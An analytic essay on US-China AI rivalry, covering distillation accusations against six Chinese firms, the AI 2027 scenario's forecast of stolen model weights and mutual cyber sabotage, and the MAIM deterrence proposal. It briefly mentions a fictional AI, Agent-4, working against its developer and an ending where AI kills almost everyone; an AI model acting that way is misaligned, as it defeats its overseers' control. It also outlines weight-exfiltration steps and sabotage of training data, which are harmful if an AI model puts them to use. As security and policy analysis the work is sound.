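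China rejected the September proposal. According to Stan, its commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes experts who say that Americans who want to slow down and those who want to race both want to contain China. That is partly true of Amodei, who wants to deny China chips and to slow American companies only as far as their lead allows. It poorly describes the employees' letter, which called for an international effort.

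Shultz objects that Amodei implied without evidence that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China's minister of state security did list six risks from AI that September. But one of them was a threat to the political regime, so the Chinese government may not be worried about the same dangers as Amodei.

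Sacks opposed the proposal. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. He wanted product liability to discipline them, not government approval. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) describes the same challenge to companies that seek Washington's permission. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

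Sacks mainly criticizes American regulation, and in June he stressed that too much of it would make the United States lose its lead to China. A voluntary slowdown would shrink that lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. His position is consistent only if he expects companies to slow down less when they can choose, or thinks an approval system would last long after the reason for it had gone.

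## The 2026 American warning about Chinese copying of AI models

Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation to protect the American lead. Four days before he published his September proposal, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their AI development around copying American models. If the agencies are right, American companies are losing much of their lead through services they sell, which has little to do with the skill of China's hackers.

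### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to be better at fixing faulty computer programs. It sends 100,000 of them to a stronger model, such as Claude, and saves the corrected versions with Claude's explanations. It then trains its own model to predict those answers word by word, until the model can fix programs it has never seen. The company doesn't have to pay programmers to write 100,000 solutions.

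CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, points out that the copier chooses which skills to acquire by choosing what to ask. The company in the example would learn almost nothing about medicine from Claude. AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In the original form of distillation, published in 2015, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can only train on the finished text. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data.

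A model trained on another model's outputs usually gains only part of the original's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The gaps were much smaller on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3% and the two smaller models scored 94.3% and 83.9%, respectively.

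Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities the thief never thought to ask about, whereas a company that distils a model gets only text and needs its own model, chips and skilled researchers to use it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and American developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts and resellers. That breaks a contract and may be fraud, but it doesn't require breaking into a company's servers. Fortune (2026) drew the same contrast in June, when Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude through seemingly ordinary use.

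### What the agencies allege

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

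The agencies attributed the copying to the companies, not to the MSS or the PLA. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

The agencies' published evidence consists largely of lists of the American models each company copied, approximate dates, and the skills the company wanted, such as software engineering or legal work. They write, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot include no account records, sample exchanges or totals, so outsiders can't check them. The agencies may have good reason to withhold such details, which would show the companies how they were caught.

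Some of the details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not exist until September 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of R1 and V3, which would explain part of the problem. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. These flaws are a reason not to rely on the lists for details, but they don't make the main accusation false.

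The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that copying is the "core" of the companies' strategy. A large campaign shows that a company thought copying was worth the money, but not how much worse its models would have been without copying.

Anthropic had published more numbers in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that other companies had seen the same activity on their services. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the episode to argue for controls on chip exports. But it holds the records of who used Claude, and its totals are specific enough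 for the accused companies to dispute.

### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and openness, but she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

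DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that China's foreign ministry had not answered the claims about individual companies and that, as far as anyone knew, the companies hadn't either. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because companies facing sanctions have legal reasons to say little.

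The ministry is right that Americans distil Chinese models. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, cites Thinking Machines, an American developer that used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 and allowed such use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it for their models. The charge of a double standard is stronger where American companies themselves took material without permission. The Next Web notes that they face many lawsuits over training data they did not license.

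The most specific reply came in July, after Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a new model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce repeated the point about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

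Xian's dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution late in training. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Xian's reply also doesn't address the older Claude models on the agencies' list.

### How much copying contributes

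Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. An article in War on the Rocks calls distillation a major reason the gap is narrowing. It cites a leaderboard on which the American lead shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, but those figures don't show whether distillation caused the change.

Chinese models were also fairly close to American ones before the alleged campaigns. On Epoch AI's broad index of test results, they have trailed by seven months on average since 2023 and never by more than 14, so they were at most 14 months behind in late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give. Some copying may have begun sooner, and without copying the gap might have grown as American companies bought more chips.

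Epoch AI's April essay tried to estimate the effect by comparing distillation with computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the agencies' Z.AI) combined. Could distillation make up for a tenfold disadvantage? The essay considers three pieces of evidence:

- Smaller models trained on R1's outputs matched models that had needed several times more computing on the science test, and far more on the mathematics test.
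- The American model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so its own contribution was probably smaller.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do much worse on some tests.

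The essay concludes that distillation probably cuts the computing needed by a factor of several, but less than ten, though it calls this estimate a weak guess. If distillation cuts the computing needed to a third, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power can do work that would otherwise take three tenths. That is a large benefit, but it doesn't explain how the company would close the rest of the gap with Anthropic. Taboga also treats the effectiveness of distillation as unresolved.

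Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were too few to matter. He thought MiniMax and Moonshot might together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3, which he helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens of similar data. However, Anthropic's count may miss most of DeepSeek's copying. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security.

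Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. The best models now learn much of what they can do by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at tasks, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Copied answers help most when a developer begins teaching a model a new kind of task. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert wrote that distillation was becoming less important and that Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to Kimi K3. He trains open models on synthetic data, so he has an interest in defending the practice, but he also knows from experience how much work remains after training on another model's answers.

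Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects that ending distillation would set some Chinese companies back only temporarily. He thinks independent developers would suffer most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

Together, these estimates suggest that copying saves some Chinese companies a good deal of time and money. They don't support the agencies' claim that copying is the core of what all six companies do, though the agencies may have secret evidence for that claim.

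American officials have also played down what copying can achieve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. Kratsios argued in April that abilities gained this way might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Bessent's "never" is too strong. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, partly because it had learned from Opus. A company that catches up by copying can also then add its own improvements.

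### Copying and cyber power

Distillation takes little hacking skill. The copier needs accounts, money, and researchers who know what to ask the model and how to train on its answers. The accusation of distillation is therefore not evidence that China could steal weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is easy to add to a list of Chinese hacks, though, because the NSA, CISA and the FBI published it as a cybersecurity advisory, as they did with their findings on Salt Typhoon.

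The copying might be slight evidence against the idea that China already has those weights. A company that had Claude's weights could produce as many answers as its chips allowed, along with the probabilities that Anthropic keeps hidden, without the risk of having its account closed. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with MiniMax. Companies short of chips also have a reason to keep using Claude through Anthropic, because it then runs on Anthropic's computers.

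Better protection for the weights would not stop the copying. At about four bytes per token, Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens comes to 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, not much less than a two-terabyte model. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of a file that size, but the answers went out in millions of separate replies to customers, and Anthropic has to send those replies to sell Claude.

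Export controls don't cover distillation, according to Fortune. Developers need other defences, such as checking who their customers are and watching for unusual patterns of use. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use. Lambert thinks preventing distillation completely is almost impossible.

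A developer can protect its best model from distillation by not releasing it, because outsiders then can't collect its answers to train their own models. Hackers who got into the developer's servers could still steal the model, so China's hacking ability matters most for the models that American companies haven't released.

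## AI 2027: a forecast in which each side hacks the other

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about how AI might develop. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, Chinese spies steal an unreleased model from OpenBrain, an invented company that leads American AI development. The theft brings DeepCent, its invented Chinese counterpart, close behind OpenBrain, and both countries then try to sabotage each other's research.

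These numbers come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by Romeo Dean, one of the five authors, who worked on the project part-time while studying computer science at Harvard. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they tried to choose the most likely course for the most important points, then filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely.

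### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026 of the story, China is about six months behind and has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. They wait for Agent-2, which triples the speed at which OpenBrain finds better methods, and steal it in February 2027:

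1. An insider with an administrator's access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the hackers a way into about 25 servers that run the model.
2. The hackers work out the encryption keys from traces that the processors leave as they run.
3. Each server sends out about 4% of the model, roughly 100 gigabytes, at just under one gigabyte per second.
4. The pieces travel to China by separate routes, and the thieves decrypt them there.

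The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An older OpenBrain model that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, but too late to stop it.

The theft is this quick because OpenBrain hasn't limited how fast data can leave. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying model weights "trivial" for someone with unthrottled access to them. With a limit of one megabyte per second, transferring the story's three-terabyte model would take about 35 days. Dean's supplement gives a larger size for the leading model, 10 terabytes in April 2027, but without a limit, 25 servers each sending one gigabyte per second could transfer it in about seven minutes.

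The plan depends on an insider as well as on the skill of China's hackers. Dean expects that in December 2026 about 2,000 OpenBrain employees will have access to important recent methods, and that 20 of them will be passing information to China. This estimate has a small basis, since it draws on a single wartime project. He started from a rate of 0.5%, which he says roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1% for 2026.

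### Why China becomes harder to hack

The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has gathered 40% of its AI computing power at a site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and cut the site off from outside networks.

Dean rates both companies on RAND's five-level security scale. He rates the security of model weights and methods separately because methods are much harder to protect. A company reaches a level when it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker. To steal weights, an attacker must take the leading model in under two months, while stealing methods requires only a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes of text from the past month.

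| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, OpenBrain | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Weights, DeepCent | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Methods, OpenBrain | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Methods, DeepCent | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

DeepCent protects its model weights almost as well as OpenBrain at the end of 2026 and clearly better by April 2027. Dean gives two main reasons. First, China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, so government help with security arrives earlier than in the United States. Second, China can guard one large site more easily than OpenBrain can guard data centres in many places. China's motive for this security is mostly fear of sabotage.

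Isolation would make an attack harder, though it did not stop Stuxnet. Putting so many chips in one place also means a single successful attack could do more damage.

OpenBrain stays ahead in methods until the summer of 2027. Chinese developers have little reason to keep secrets while they are behind, and can learn from one another. Dean thinks an amateur might have obtained important American methods in early 2025 by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. He writes that stealing methods takes about a millionth as much data as stealing weights, but his figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

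OpenBrain eventually protects its methods by letting AI do most of the research and cutting the number of people with access to 100. The American government catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027 by wiretapping employees. In his table, Dean rates OpenBrain's protection of its methods at level 5 that December, although in his text he expects it to reach that level only in 2028.

### AI hackers and sabotage

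In the story, AI systems do most of the hacking by 2027. Dean measures their ability by a "hacking horizon". A model with a five-hour horizon can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people five hours. The table below also gives his figures for how many times faster AI makes each company's research on methods, compared with human researchers working alone.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
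|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon, OpenBrain | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Hacking horizon, DeepCent | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Research speed-up, OpenBrain | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Research speed-up, DeepCent | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Slowdown the US causes China | under 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown China causes the US | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

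At 2,000 working hours a year, OpenBrain's final horizon corresponds to a century of work by the five-person team, and DeepCent's to two years.

AI 2027 predicts that sabotage will begin in 2026 with small attempts to corrupt training data. In its scenario, both sides try to stay hidden at first, because an undiscovered bug can disrupt research for weeks. As tensions rise they act more openly, and each uses its own AI systems to find and fix flaws. China's isolation keeps its programme running, but by December 2027 OpenBrain's models are so much better at hacking that they slow the Chinese programme by 40%. China's weaker models slow the United States by only 5%, even though American data centres are more spread out.

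Dean explains his percentages in a footnote about August 2027. He writes that without Chinese sabotage, the American speed-up would have been 27.78 instead of 25, which makes the reduction 10%. But his table gives 3% for Chinese sabotage of the United States that month and 10% for American sabotage of China, so he seems to have used the wrong row. With 3%, the American speed-up would have been about 25.8 without sabotage.

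By the same method, little of the final gap is due to hacking. In December 2027 DeepCent's speed-up is 200, which is 60% of the 333 it would be without sabotage. OpenBrain's is 1,000, which is 95% of the roughly 1,053 it would be. Without sabotage, OpenBrain's speed-up would therefore still be about 3.2 times DeepCent's, compared with 5 times in the forecast. In the story, DeepCent progresses more slowly mainly because it is short of chips.

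Dean supports the 40% figure with a poll of about ten people. They were told to suppose that China's best AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and were asked how long the best American AI's horizon would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the United States' lead within three months. The combined answer was about 23 days. Gaining a month in three means slowing China by about a third, so a 50 to 1 ratio between the two horizons in December 2027 could plausibly produce a 40% slowdown.

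This step has several problems. The respondents were thinking of a Chinese AI that could do a day's work, while Dean applies their ratio to one that can do two years' work. A defender that capable might find most of the attacker's bugs, however good the attacker was. Dean also doesn't explain how he combined the answers. If he averaged them, his figure of 23.2 days could have come from eight people answering 5 days and two answering 96.

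The ratio also reaches 50 to 1 very late. Until August 2027 it is never more than about 4 to 1, far below the poll's threshold. Over the next four months, OpenBrain's horizon grows 500-fold and DeepCent's 40-fold. Dean says he extended the horizons using the trend in research speed-ups, but the speed-ups grow only 40-fold and 20-fold over the same months. If the horizons had grown at those rates, the ratio in December would be 8 to 1, and the poll would not support a slowdown of a third.

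Even in the scenario, some people at OpenBrain doubt that hacking would be enough to keep their lead. In October 2027 they argue against slowing down, partly because sabotaging DeepCent that much would probably require physical strikes.

The 5% for Chinese sabotage may be too low. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found leading American data centres vulnerable to relatively cheap sabotage. If so, China might be able to do serious damage without having better AI hackers than the US.

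### What the polls can support

The theft itself has somewhat broader support. In a poll at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. Respondents could have agreed whether they put the chance of a theft at 55% or 95%, so the 78% isn't an estimate of that chance. The question didn't name China, and it allowed almost three years more than the story does.

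People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than other experts do. They also know more about the subject, so their views deserve some weight, but the views of 27 attendees can't establish a probability.

In the same poll, 17 respondents agreed that no company would secure its weights to level 5 unless the government helped and either required or strongly encouraged it. Fifteen disagreed that a government programme of more than $100 billion could get a whole AI project to that level in under six months. Dean's forecast matches both majority views, since OpenBrain needs the government's help and about a year to reach level 5.

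Elsewhere Dean departs from the estimates of the smaller group of ten, whom he polled in January 2025. They gave a 46.9% chance that the American government would discover a theft in 2027 within a month, and a 41.5% chance that a cluster like Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, would reach level 5 before 2028. He raised both because AI progress and government involvement are unusually fast in the story. This is a reasonable way to keep a scenario consistent, but it means the polls don't independently support the speed of the American response.

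The AI Futures Project also runs war games, but they provide no evidence that the theft would succeed, because they start in the story's April 2027, after China has stolen the weights. The project explains that it thinks company security is unlikely to become good enough to stop China soon.

### The forecast so far

The scenario's theft happens in February 2027, so nobody can check it yet. The forecasts for American security in 2025 and 2026 look fairly accurate. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Cyber Global Risk* reported that workshop participants were concerned that many AI companies still had security close to that of universities or start-ups. By December, reviewers placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level 3, while Dean had expected level 3.3 for model weights.

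The forecast's predictions about China have been less accurate. In September 2026, American agencies were still accusing six Chinese companies of copying, and there is no public sign that China has merged them or moved them to one guarded site. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although Dean expected the leading Chinese developer to be guarding its weights at about level 3 by then. Chinese companies may protect unreleased models better, but China would have to change its approach quickly to be ahead on security by April 2027.

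AI hacking has developed at least as fast as the story predicted. The AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and judged that AI was already very good at helping human hackers, but was unsure how much AI could do alone. Mythos Preview settled much of that doubt in April. In the story, AI is still slightly worse than the best human hackers in February 2027.

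The American lead in hacking that Dean forecasts also looks realistic for now. He expects OpenBrain's horizon to grow sixfold during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind. At Dean's growth rate, a country that far behind would have a horizon 2.4 to 2.8 times shorter, and his figure for December 2026 is 2.5. Epoch AI's estimate therefore supports his forecast for 2026, but not the jump to 50 to 1 a year later.

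The sabotage figures for 2026 are too small to check. A 2% slowdown sets a developer back about a week over a year, and outsiders could not distinguish that from ordinary delays.

AI 2027's forecasters have revised their view of its timetable in both directions. In early 2026 they calculated that measurable AI progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their written review didn't discuss security levels or sabotage. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic five months ahead of the story's schedule (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They relied mainly on the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about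 twice as fast as in the past.

FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality. Faster progress would allow Dean's sabotage figures to be tested sooner, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

The race is also closer than AI 2027 predicted. The the scenario placed other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but the authors' review put the lead among the top companies at zero to two months. A thief could therefore target whichever leading company had the weakest security. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, rather than six, so China has less to gain from stealing a released model than it does in the story.

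### Whether China could steal again

Critics find it naive to suppose that China could steal the weights only once, because it would already have insiders at OpenBrain and know how the company's systems worked. One of the authors replied that including a second theft had been a toss-up. They decided against it partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, and because China was by then only two or three months behind and would gain less from it.

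The main new obstacle is a limit on outgoing data. The next model, Agent-3, takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes enough fast connections that copying it would take more than three months. The limit gives less protection if models shrink. Dean expects the leading model to take up 5 terabytes by December 2027, so at the same speed a thief would need about six weeks. Compressing Agent-3 to a quarter of its original size would cut its copying time to a little over three weeks.

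A forecaster who commented on a draft found Dean's security levels plausible but thought China would probably steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing data because of smaller models and better compression. He also pointed out that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good, so two thefts would give China most of them. The objection is convincing, because a determined state would presumably plan its second attempt before the first alerted the victim.

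Another objection is that the forecast ignores distillation, which doesn't require hacking. Distillation would help DeepCent less in the story than it helps Chinese companies now, because OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2. DeepCent could still distill Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenBrain releases in July 2027, and other American companies' models.

The authors are also less sure about sabotage than Dean's percentages suggest. The author who replied to critics called it under-explored and said they had assumed the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's 40% against 5%. He added that if attackers had more of an advantage over defenders, sabotage could slow both countries and change the story considerably.

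### Theft as a reason to race or to pause

In the scenario for September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 because it seems to be working against the company. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind, and the earlier theft has left them little time to investigate. AI 2027 has one ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and humans survive. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had trouble writing a realistic good ending if making AI safe required a pause of more than a few months.

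Some critics think readers take the story mainly as a warning about China. Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read it. When asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Defenders of the story reply that he at least took the idea of a pause seriously.

*AI 2027* describes itself as a prediction, not a recommendation. In November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced AI, ideally with an international agreement to follow. One of their reasons was that China could probably steal the training methods for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps its weights. Aschenbrenner had used the same danger to argue for staying ahead.

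## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects but keep racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month earlier, in March 2025, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep both countries from racing to superintelligence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

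### From dominance to sabotage

The argument has four steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than its rivals and might even disable their nuclear forces.
2. The rivals couldn't trust a promise that it wouldn't do so, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded.
4. Each country can foresee this, so none will make the attempt.

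The first step requires one country to get far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that this will happen, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even a short lead could become overwhelming once AI does all the research on better AI, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

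*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal by MIRI, sets out the means of sabotage as a ladder of escalation. MIRI is a research institute that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. The ladder starts with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and moves up to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A country that starts with covert sabotage gives its rival several chances to back down.

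Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, to allow inspections, and to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. "Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

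### What each side must be able to do

For the threat to restrain both countries, three things have to be true:

- Each can see how far the other's project has got.
- Each can disable that project in time.
- Neither can fully protect its own.

MAIM doesn't require the two countries to be equally good at hacking. It could work even if American hackers are still better than Chinese ones, as long as China can stop an American project. Two equally skilled countries could not deter each other this way if both had excellent defences. The Dutch judgment that China has drawn level in offence is therefore weak evidence about whether MAIM would work.

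The United States has already missed important Chinese progress. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies who count chips and data centres can miss a better training method, and they can also raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines the United States sabotaging a Chinese chip stockpile meant for an ordinary cloud service. He thinks China can see more of its rival's progress, because American developers have poor security and Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate. There is good evidence that American developers have poor security, but little public evidence about how hard Chinese developers are to infiltrate.

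Hendrycks and Khoja say both countries can already disable a rival's project. They point to lax security, fragile supply chains for AI hardware, and data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. But they cite no case of a state sabotaging an AI developer. China has had access to American utilities, and the United States probably helped build Stuxnet, but neither shows that a country could stop a well-funded AI project that is racing to finish.

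If only one country can sabotage the other, MAIM restrains only the vulnerable one. If China could disable American projects but the United States couldn't reach Chinese ones, American companies would have to hold back while Chinese companies went ahead. Washington would then have a strong reason to harden its data centres or use force. The advantage could switch sides, since *AI 2027* forecasts that American sabotage will eventually do far more damage than Chinese sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a similar danger with Russia, which might prefer war if it could no longer hope to disrupt or steal the leading models.

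### If cyberattacks stop working

If isolating data centres from outside networks defeats cyberattacks, an attacker is left with insiders and physical force.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that threats of force would be believable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit that many. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who apparently worked on the MAIM paper, says there are still few data centres capable of training the leading models.

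Even if a few missiles were enough, they would land on the territory of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Although a short list of targets makes an attack easier to carry out, China's leaders might still decide that American superintelligence was the smaller risk.

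### Guarding the weights but staying vulnerable

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that AI companies guard their model weights, which seems to conflict with the need to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reconcile the two by mainly trying to keep the weights from terrorists and other rogue groups, who might use a stolen model to make a biological weapon. A rival superpower would still be able to get in. On RAND's scale, that would mean aiming for roughly level 3 or 4 rather than level 5.

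According to the comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack", because theft narrows the gap between the countries and so removes the threat of domination.

Theft and sabotage have opposite effects on the other dangers that worry Hendrycks and his co-authors. Successful sabotage leaves nobody with the dangerous model, while theft leaves two countries with it, and either could lose control of it or let it leak to terrorists. A country that expects to steal the finished model also has less reason to stop its rival from building it.

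### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. It doesn't get superintelligence in either case, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

When a country has much more to gain from winning the race than to lose from a failed attempt, sabotage must be very likely to succeed for the threat to deter it. As a rough illustration, suppose the country values winning at 100 and a failed attempt wastes money worth 10. Its rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project, a 90% chance of reaching it in time and a 90% chance of doing lasting damage. Sabotage then succeeds 73% of the time (0.9³), but trying is still worth about 20 on average (0.27 × 100 − 0.73 × 10), compared with nothing for holding back. The rival would need to succeed more than about 91% of the time to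 make trying worse than holding back. If a failed attempt led to a war and a loss of 100 instead of 10, the country would lose 46 on average by trying.

MIRI makes the same point using deterrence theory, which distinguishes between threatening to make a country's action fail (denial) and threatening to make the country regret it (punishment). MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay an AI project, so MAIM would need threats of punishment, which are more likely to lead to war. MIRI concedes that cautious leaders might still hold back if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment.

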